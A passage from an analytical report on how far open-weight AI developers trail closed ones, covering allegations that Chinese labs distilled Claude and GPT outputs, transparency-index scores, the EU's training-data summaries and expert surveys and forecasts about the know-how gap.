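These results differ markedly from those of 2023. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, largely from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the answers, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and gained little on tasks that the data didn't cover. Since then, teacher models have begun to write out long chains of reasoning, which are much more informative than short answers. Developers can also discard solutions that end in a wrong answer,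 and they start from better base models. The old finding still partly applies to factual knowledge, where OpenAI's mini models are often weak.

DeepSeek's experiment may overstate how much developers can gain by training on a closed model's outputs, because R1's reasoning is visible, unlike that of most closed models. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a closed model's outputs are very hard to train on without the reasoning. Whether Chinese companies obtained the hidden reasoning anyway is part of a dispute that became serious in 2026.

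### What American developers allege

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms by training on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek targeted Claude's reasoning and had Claude grade answers, as is done in reinforcement learning, while Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek earlier that month in a letter to a US House committee.

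The claimed volumes then grew quickly. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks to people linked to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. A further report in September covered seven Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them. Dividing by the length of each period makes them easier to compare:

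| Developer | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
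| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

The White House's science and technology office had published a memo on distillation by May, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory which claims that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, not a supplement to it. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. It also disputes DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying that the figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). On 30 September, Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top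 Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot.

The companies have said little in public. CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment, but its article includes no reply from any of them (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published its own article (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress and said the whole industry uses distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

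### What outsiders can check

The counts come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic says it used network addresses and request data to attribute the February campaigns with high confidence, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. The agencies' advisory adds official support. But EconoTimes points out that these disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

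Even an accurate count of exchanges would be a poor measure of D. In February, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That would be enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, since Olmo 3's comparable dataset had about 20 billion. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. But on his assumption they would contain up to 3.75 billion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students. The September figure for DeepSeek is also 80 times larger than the one he judged.

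Some of those exchanges may have been used to answer customers rather than to train models. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports an allegation that Moonshot passed about 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service in that period may have been scoring Claude. Evaluators can rule this out by running the downloaded weights themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

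Infobae also reports a claim that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning, and used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and study model architectures. Help with research differs from distillation because it can improve Alibaba's own recipe, so the benefit would remain after Alibaba lost access to Claude.

Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs. Analysts have also compared the words and phrases that different models overuse. The results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, though Ho is unsure how much weight this deserves. Neither kind of evidence shows how much training on closed models' outputs improved the models.

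Experts disagree about which models' outputs a model was trained on. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports US agencies' claim that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect because there wasn't enough time. Anthropic released it in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so any influence would have had to come very late in training.

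Anthropic's interest in the outcome is another reason for caution, since it has long argued for tighter chip controls. In *2028*, Anthropic suggests that closing loopholes in those controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Compared with a current lag of about seven months, that implies the loopholes and distillation together save Chinese developers 5 to 17 months. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that saving it attributes to distillation.

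### Could reinforcement learning replace the teacher?

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. Developers use it in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning produces the largest improvements. During reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, so a company still needs its own environments, verifiers and chips, however much data it has distilled.

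Millidge adds that developers can do without closed models' outputs at the start by sampling many answers from their own model and training on the best, which works but uses more compute. The version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without worked examples reached 71.0% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for the finished version. The two versions also differ in other ways, and both started from DeepSeek-V3, which the American agencies say had learned from American models. The comparison therefore shows that a model can learn to reason without a separate set of worked examples, but closed models' outputs may still have contributed through DeepSeek-V3.

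Microsoft reportedly also used no examples from other models when it trained a recent model to reason. Millidge doubts that Microsoft removed every trace of such examples, because they are now all over the internet.

Distillation probably helps most when a developer enters an unfamiliar field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A first set of solutions from a closed model would give an open developer something to build on, but the developer would still have to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. He believes distillation's share of final performance has been falling as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the growing number of exchanges with closed models, since a company can collect more data while benefiting less from each token.

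Choosing a teacher model also takes skill, because the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from, and text from some teachers unexpectedly makes the student worse. OpenAI described increasingly elaborate methods in its February letter. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Chinese developers had moved from collecting reasoning to combining machine-generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training on preferred answers. Part of the ability that seems to come from the teacher therefore comes from the developer's own skill.

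Millidge notes that Western companies also get demonstrations by paying human experts to write out solutions, and thinks Chinese companies could do the same but prefer models because they are cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to closed models would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent companies more than large ones.

Millidge and Lambert know the process well, but both have worked on projects that train on other models' outputs, so they also have a stake in the answer. Their argument about reinforcement learning is convincing for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It is weaker for writing or legal analysis, where no program can score an attempt reliably and a strong model's judgement is harder to replace. For open-weight companies with good reinforcement learning of their own, D seems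 more likely to be two or three than five.

### Closed developers use other models too

Some closed developers also learn from rivals' models. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget. The D in the accounting identity should therefore be the open developer's gain from distillation divided by the closed developer's. If both had gained threefold, D would be 1 and the comparison would need no correction. Closed developers also learn from open developers' papers, which raises their know-how without distillation.

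Distillation within a closed company can push the estimate in the opposite direction. Closed developers train their smaller products on the outputs of larger models, some of which they never release. Lambert believes this is largely why Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus. If an outsider counts only the compute used to train Sonnet, Anthropic's recipe will look more efficient than it is, because much of Sonnet's ability came from a larger model's training run, and the estimated know-how ratio will be too high.

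The same confusion affects estimates of progress over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, discusses a finding that the compute needed to run a model of given quality falls about threefold a year. The essay proposes that distillation from ever-better large models explains most of this fall. If so, small models are improving largely because the large models they learn from are improving, and their efficiency is a poor guide to how much anyone has learned about training.

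### How to isolate the effect

A direct test would train the same recipe with and without closed models' outputs. Both versions would need the same base model, practice problems, number of training tokens and reinforcement learning. The result will depend on what replaces the closed model's solutions, so a good experiment would include several alternatives:

| Source of the replacement solutions | What the comparison would measure |
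|---|---|
| The student's own correct answers | The value of having any teacher |
| Hired experts | The gain that remains if a company pays people instead |
| An open-weight model | The extra value of a closed teacher |

The last comparison is easy to contaminate. The American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its model Inkling on outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's ability could have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines using Claude. Web pages written since ChatGPT's release also contain text from closed models, so the base model would ideally learn only from older pages.

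The researchers should test each version after imitation and again after reinforcement learning, using private questions from several fields. They should also repeat the runs at different compute levels to see how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it adds 12 points. If the version with closed outputs led by 9 points after imitation, D would be 10^(9/12), or 5.6. If the lead shrank to 3 points after reinforcement learning, D would be only 1.8, and Millidge would be largely right.

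Training a competing model on Claude's or GPT's outputs breaches their developers' terms, so researchers would need permission to run the test. A developer of closed models could run it most easily, though outsiders would want to see the data.

Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a cruder test. In October 2026 the company claimed that they had left distillers with 90 to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes. If distillation keeps the lag short, models that Chinese developers begin training after that date should fall further behind, especially in the coding and tool use that the developers had sought from Claude. But tighter chip supplies could also lengthen the lag, and developers who had already stored enough of Claude's answers might not fall further behind for some time.

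## What do transparency scores reveal about undisclosed training knowledge?

Transparency scores show that the public knows least about the data and computing power used in training, but they can't show how much the missing knowledge is worth. A company's total score can also mislead. In the best-known scoring exercise, OpenAI scored higher than DeepSeek in 2025, although DeepSeek had disclosed far more about how it trained its model.

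That exercise is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot.) The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, called indicators, worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition, from December 2025, which appears to be the latest. A journal published the paper in 2026, but there seems to have been no new round of scoring.

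### How companies earn points

The first 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and compute. The next 30 cover the model itself and its release, and the last 36 cover its use and the company's policies.

The index team asked each of 23 companies for a report answering all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven agreed, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. For six others, among them Anthropic and DeepSeek, the team searched the companies' websites, papers and model documentation, with help from an AI agent. Two team members then scored every answer independently. They agreed in 89% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

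Each company had a week to respond to its draft scores. On average, the companies clarified or corrected 19 answers and gained almost 10 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

A company can also use its report to publish new information, so the score partly measures how much effort the company puts into answering. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Secretive companies are presumably also less willing to write reports, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because the two groups were proportionally closer on six indicators that depend on publicly available material, such as released code or a change log. On those, they averaged 4.6 and 3.5 points.

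### How much did transparency fall?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and Mistral from 55 to 18.

This comparison exaggerates the decline. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 are new, and the team modified, split or merged older ones to make the remaining 36. Several became stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. A few became easier, because companies now have to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

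The index also covered different companies each year. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers, and only nine of them returned in 2025. Among those nine, the average fell by 5 to 6 points, about a third of the decline in the overall average. Much of the rest comes from the low scores of four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, gives DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26.

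Mistral's score may have fallen because the index assessed an open-weight model in 2024 and the closed Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, and because Mistral stopped submitting its own report. Meta submitted one but published no technical report for Llama 4, and it lost points in all three parts of the index.

The unchanged indicators give a fairer comparison. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider but stopped disclosing this information. Each company lost one point, though only AI21's omission would matter to someone trying to train a similar model.

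### Which indicators would help someone train a model?

Most of the index has nothing to do with training know-how, because its purpose is to inform customers, researchers and governments. The table sorts the indicators by whether a full answer would help a rival developer:

| Subject | Would help | Would help little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | 8, such as sources of synthetic data | 4, such as the pay of data workers |
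| How the developer processed the data | 3 | 0 |
| Size and composition of the data | 5 | 0 |
| Compute | 5, such as the amount used for experiments | 4, such as water consumption |
| Training stages, objectives and code | 3 | 0 |
| Cost and organization | 0 | 2 |
| Architecture and parent models | 3 | 1, the speed of the finished model |
| Access, risks, release, usage, policies and impact | 0 | 62 |

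By this count, 27 indicators would help. Some cases are debatable, since a model's cost hints at its scale, for instance, and releasing the weights reveals the architecture. But a company could still earn around 70 points while disclosing almost nothing about how it trains its models.

Wan and colleagues publish percentage scores for the larger groups of indicators. Four groups, with 30 indicators in total, cover data sources, data properties, compute and basic information about the model. Converting the percentages back into points gives a rough training-related score:

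| Developer and model | Data sources (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) | Training-related (of 30) | All other indicators (of 70) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 30 | 65 | 95 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 42 | 46 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 34 | 35 |
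| DeepSeek, R1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 31 |

Ranking the developers other than IBM by training disclosure instead of total score reverses their order. The three closed developers have higher totals than DeepSeek and Meta but disclosed between a tenth and half as much about training. They earned their points mostly by publishing usage rules, describing safety measures and explaining how they release models.

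The four groups don't exactly match the 27 useful indicators, because they include questions about carbon emissions and leave out six indicators about data processing and training methods. Adding those six would barely raise the scores of OpenAI or Anthropic, since Wan and colleagues report that each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources.

Open-weight developers average 50 points, compared with 35 for closed developers, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead, so it doesn't show that open-weight companies generally reveal their recipes. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose models matter more for the gap with the frontier, average only 30. They answer about a third or less of the training-related questions.

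### Why a count of disclosures doesn't measure knowledge

A company can earn some transparency points by disclosing very little. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek earned two points, for its data-processing methods and their purpose, with a general statement that it filters out personal information, hate speech, pornography, violence and spam. Nobody could rebuild its filters from that statement. DeepSeek scored zero on the next indicator, which covers how it carries out the filtering.

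A company can disclose more useful information and still earn no points. The same report quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained its base model V3 on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding machine-generated text, but that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is directly relevant to how much DeepSeek gained from other models' outputs, but it earned no point because the question was about methods of acquiring data, and DeepSeek had not said which texts it crawled and which came from existing collections. The scorers also judge only whether a company has answered the question, and have no way to check whether the answer is true.

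The scoring of compute is just as uneven. According to Wan and colleagues, only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclose how much compute they used for the final training run. Yet DeepSeek has published V3's active parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, which are enough to calculate the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates. Meta disclosed that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Wan and colleagues list this as a partial step back from 2024, when Meta gave the number of processors it used. But processor-hours are more useful for estimating training compute, because they account for how long the processors ran.

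Equal weighting makes the total even harder to interpret. A company earns three points for reporting its energy use, carbon emissions and water consumption, and also three for revealing its training stages, learning objectives and complete training code. No indicator directly covers settings such as the clipping limit that DeepSeek left out of its first report on R1.

Suppose one developer withholds 20 details, each of which would save a rival 1% of its compute. If the savings multiply, the rival needs about 1.2 times (1.01²⁰) as much compute without them. A second developer discloses all 20 details but withholds one method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10, which is roughly the gain some researchers attribute to the step to reasoning models. If each item counts for one point, the second developer scores 19 points higher even though it keeps a far larger advantage.

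A company can also score low without having any valuable secrets. xAI earned one training-related point out of 30, but its undisclosed recipe could be ordinary or brilliant. And a high score does not show that a model is capable. IBM's Granite 3 model has 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the larger Olmo 3, and the whole project cost an estimated $10 million. Even a complete account of how IBM trained it would not show a rival how to build a frontier model.

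### A checklist built for openness

The Model Openness Framework, proposed in 2024, avoids one of these problems by sorting models into classes instead of adding up points. The lowest class requires a developer to release the weights and architecture with basic documentation. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints. All of these components must have open licences.

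Because each class includes the requirements of the one below, a company can't make up for missing training data with a thorough usage policy. Writer scored 72 on the transparency index but would not reach even the lowest class, because it keeps its flagship model's weights closed. DeepSeek's R1 could reach the lowest class at most, because DeepSeek released neither the training data nor the training code.

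This seems the better instrument for defining a baseline of public knowledge. It requires the materials that an outsider would need to rerun the training, and its highest class is meant to describe models such as Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon. The transparency index covers companies but not non-profit developers such as Ai2, so it omits some of the most complete public recipes.

The framework is less useful for closed models because they all fall outside its classes, whether their developers publish a long technical report or nothing. It also doesn't measure the value of a recipe, so a poor model and an excellent one belong in the same class if both are completely documented.

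### What the EU's training-data summaries add

Both of these approaches depend on what companies choose to reveal. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The rules for such models took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Developers must publish the summary even if they refuse to take part in the index or have not signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the code when Wan and colleagues wrote.

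The index team aligned its data questions with the categories in the template and expects the summaries to raise scores in later editions. The summaries should make it easier to compare companies' data sources and to see, for instance, whether a developer used licensed or machine-generated text.

The summaries probably won't reveal much about recipes, because they cover data and leave out most of what a rival would want to know about training methods and compute. Developers also don't have to disclose the exact proportions of their data mixture. A list of sources would have let the Olmo 3 team skip only some of its experiments, because a source's value depended on how much of it they used.

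European regulators may learn more than the public does. The Code of Practice sets out what signatories should document but only encourages them to consider publishing it. Wan and colleagues conclude that the AI Act requires little public transparency from developers of these models.

### Finding the missing knowledge and tracking it

The index is most useful when read by subject. On average, companies earn 15% of the available points for the size and composition of their data, 26% for compute, 31% for data sources and 38% for basic information about the model, but 69% for usage policies. About half disclose the stages of training and their objectives. Outsiders therefore often know the broad order of the training steps but not the data and compute used in them.

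According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM is the only one of 13 companies that describes its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it, and the only one that releases code that lets outsiders train its model.

The reasons companies give for withholding information offer a clue to its value. Google declined to report its training compute, saying that such figures, together with parameter counts, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". Anthropic's report describes information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. These statements suggest that the companies think they have something to protect, but companies can also have other reasons for secrecy. Those facing copyright lawsuits have a reason to withhold information about their data even if their selection of it is unremarkable. Silence about architecture is slightly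 better evidence of valuable know-how, because copyright gives a company no reason to hide its architecture.

Missing compute figures weaken other estimates of the knowledge gap more than any other omission. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about it. The ratio C in the accounting identity is therefore least certain at the frontier, where it matters most. The problem is also spreading to smaller developers. AI21 Labs reported a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

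Individual answers can be more valuable than the scores. IBM divided the $10 million cost of its Granite 3 model into $4 million for data processing, $2 million for finding good settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training. The total was five times the cost of the final run, the top of the two-to-five range that Ben Cottier had assumed for GPT-3-like models. Writer reported a cost of $7 to 8 million, including $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues read the $6 million as the cost of the final run alone, which would make Writer's total only about 1.3 times that cost. Companies may separate research costs from training costs differently, but such figures are rare evidence of what developers spend on finding out how to train.

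Tracking the gap over time would require asking the same companies every year how much compute they used, how many tokens they trained on and in what mixture, and which other models supplied training text. The current index can't yet show changes over time in this way because most of its questions changed in 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, Zhipu AI did not reply, and Moonshot is not among the 13 companies scored.

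## What can expert judgement and forecasting add?

Experts could estimate the know-how ratio K directly, but no published survey appears to have asked them what closed companies' undisclosed techniques are worth. Existing surveys cover what drives AI progress in general, and forecasting questions about open models mostly concern replication lag. A direct survey would still be useful if it also tested respondents' accuracy.

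### How to ask for a number

Expert elicitation means collecting and combining expert judgements by a formal procedure, usually because data and models can't supply the answer. The first step is to define the quantity so precisely that two people with the same beliefs would give the same number. "How much do closed companies' secrets matter?" fails this test. A better question about K would be:

> Suppose a leading closed developer and a leading open-weight developer each train a model from scratch with 10²⁵ FLOP, using the methods they know today and without using outputs from other companies' models. How many times more compute would the open-weight developer need to match the closed developer's ECI score?

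METR (2025), which tests AI models, needed similar precision when it ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027.

Respondents should give a range as well as a best guess. For example, someone who gives 1, 3 and 15 as their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for K thinks there is a 90% chance that K lies between 1 and 15.

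The next step is to find out whose ranges deserve trust. In Cooke's method, also called the classical model, experts also answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the organizers know the answers. Each expert then receives two scores, which Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call calibration and information. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Multiplying them gives the expert's weight:

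weight = calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration scores fall below a chosen minimum get no weight. Suppose two experts answer the same ten calibration questions, and the true value falls outside the first expert's 90% range on three questions and outside the second's on five. If each expert's misses include values both above and below the ranges, their calibration scores would be about 0.31 and 0.014. Even if the second expert's information score were twice as high because of narrower ranges, the second expert would get only about one eleventh of the first's weight.

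Such testing is necessary because experts are often overconfident. Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* reviewed 33 applications of the method from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and informative results than weighting them equally.

Unpublished ablations would make good calibration questions for experts estimating the knowledge gap. For example, before Gundlach and colleagues published their results, organizers could have asked experts how much more compute a small Transformer needs with the older GeLU activation function than with SwiGLU. But an expert who judges public components well may still misjudge hidden ones.

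### What surveys say about compute, data and ideas

The closest existing questions concern the causes of AI progress. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), researchers who had recently published at two major machine-learning conferences were asked to imagine the past decade with less of one input. Of about 4,271 people contacted, 738 replied, and each saw only some of the questions. The median answers were:

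| Imagined change | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |

These figures add up to 220%, so they aren't shares of progress. Even the answers for hardware and algorithms are hard to reconcile. If total progress were the sum of their contributions, halving both would reduce it by 50%, but the medians add up to 110%. Respondents may have thought that the inputs depend on each other, because cheap hardware allows the experiments that lead to better algorithms. They may also have misunderstood the questions.

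*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the questions in a survey of 2,778 researchers. Grace and colleagues suspected misunderstandings because surprisingly many answers were exactly 0% or 100%. Respondents again thought that slower falls in hardware costs would have reduced progress the most, while researcher effort and algorithms mattered least. Grace and colleagues took the fairly even spread of answers as evidence that cheap computing is not the dominant driver of progress. This evidence is weak because the hypothetical changes differ in size. In the 2022 wording, hardware ends up four times as expensive, while the number of researchers only halves.

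In an earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of participants said that unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of progress. The rest expected less than a doubling, which suggests that they saw ideas, data or people as important limits.

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, asked American AI researchers about their own work in 2022. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry. Specialized knowledge, talent or skills were rated very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project by 90% of respondents, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute.

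The same researchers expected the causes of progress to change. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress in the past decade or would do so in the next:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

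We can learn little about frontier laboratories from this sample. Gelles and colleagues write that compute does constrain work on large general-purpose models, but that only a small minority of researchers do such work. The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it. The survey predates ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people had experience with very large training runs.

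None of these surveys measures K, even if every answer is right, because algorithms and skills that open and closed developers share cancel out of the ratio.

### What would stolen secrets be worth?

Research on the theft of training secrets is more relevant to the question. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on how AI companies could protect such knowledge. They write that theft could save a rival years of work, but deliberately don't quantify what any particular secret is worth.

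Their report explains why a single value would be misleading. A stolen training recipe is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to use it. It also loses its value when others discover the same thing or something better, which may take weeks or years. A survey question therefore has to specify who receives the knowledge and when.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, also considers theft. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines the target as the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the past month. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees of leading American companies have fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thinks even a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might obtain something important. He estimates how easily secrets could leak, but in discussing them he doesn't say how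 much compute they would save.

If Dean is right about how easily secrets leak, Chinese developers should already have many of them, and only recent discoveries should contribute much to K. Yet he expects China to remain about six months behind until it steals an American model's weights in early 2027. The two views are compatible if most of the lag comes from compute, or if developers need months to use stolen secrets.

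*AI 2027* places other companies three to nine months behind a fictional leader. At 14 ECI points a year and 10 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, that lag is equivalent to a difference of about 2 to 11 times in effective compute. But the lag is an assumption of the story, and it reflects differences in both compute and know-how.

### Forecasts of when open models catch up

Forecasters have answered more specific questions about open models, but the results often depend on the wording. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus, covered several successive years. It resolved as no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and was annulled for 2026. On 1 January 2025, however, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, was roughly 10 ECI points behind OpenAI's o1, so a yes-or-no question about the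 "frontier" can hide a gap of that size.

A forecasting question about one benchmark can resolve yes while open models still lag in general capability. *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond*, a small play-money market, asks whether the best open-weight model will be within 7 points of the best model at the end of 2026. Traders gave this a 49% chance in August 2025. In CAISI's tests of April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was already within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, although it lagged much further behind in general capability.

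A question from FutureSearch (2026) has the opposite problem. It asks whether an open-weight model will top a major leaderboard on at least 25% of the days in 2027. The answer would be no whether the best open model trailed by one point all year or by twenty.

The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a better question in 2024, which others later copied to a prediction market as *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*. It asks how much time passes between a closed model's release to a broad audience and the release of a downloadable model with at least as high an average score across diverse benchmarks. The background text gives a 24-month delay between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, but by the question's own rule the delay was 16 months. The delay is close to 24 months only if it is counted from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Forecasters who relied on the stated figure would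 have started from a baseline eight months too long.

### Those who know can't say

A researcher at OpenAI may know how efficient its methods are, but is bound by confidentiality and may own shares in the company. Employees of closed companies may exaggerate the value of secrets to justify tighter security, or play it down to make rivals look dependent on copying. Someone at an open-weight company has an interest in making its methods look strong. Each also sees only one side of the ratio. The few people who have recently worked on both sides are the best informed, but they probably also take the greatest risk by answering.

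Anonymous answers would help a little. A trusted organization could collect ranges for K, without descriptions of any technique, and publish only the combined result. Companies might still object, since Google treats even its training compute as a clue to its methods.

Outsiders can speak freely, but they infer their answers from the same public data that the other methods use. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, for example, based his guess about distillation partly on DeepSeek's published scores. Treating such a guess as separate evidence would count those scores twice.

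Asking more outsiders doesn't solve this. If n experts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the group is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. Their close agreement would look convincing, but their average would be only about 10% more accurate than one person's answer. Experts who have seen different unpublished experiments would add much more.

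### A forecast that was out of date within weeks

Another reason to test AI experts is their record on questions with known answers. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problem set from the third quarter of 2025.

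This may not be a true five-year error, because the benchmark's problems change over time and later sets may be harder. According to a reader's comment on the article, the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the earlier leading models had together solved three. The difference between the 14% forecast and the 33% result is therefore about three problems. A single miss also can't show that an expert's ranges are too narrow.

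But the error fits a pattern, since the institute's earlier work found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. For the knowledge gap, the direction of the resulting error depends on the question. Forecasters who underestimate open developers' progress will overestimate the lag, but they may still get K right if they underestimate both sides equally.

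### Two questions that could be settled

The first question tests what a written recipe is worth:

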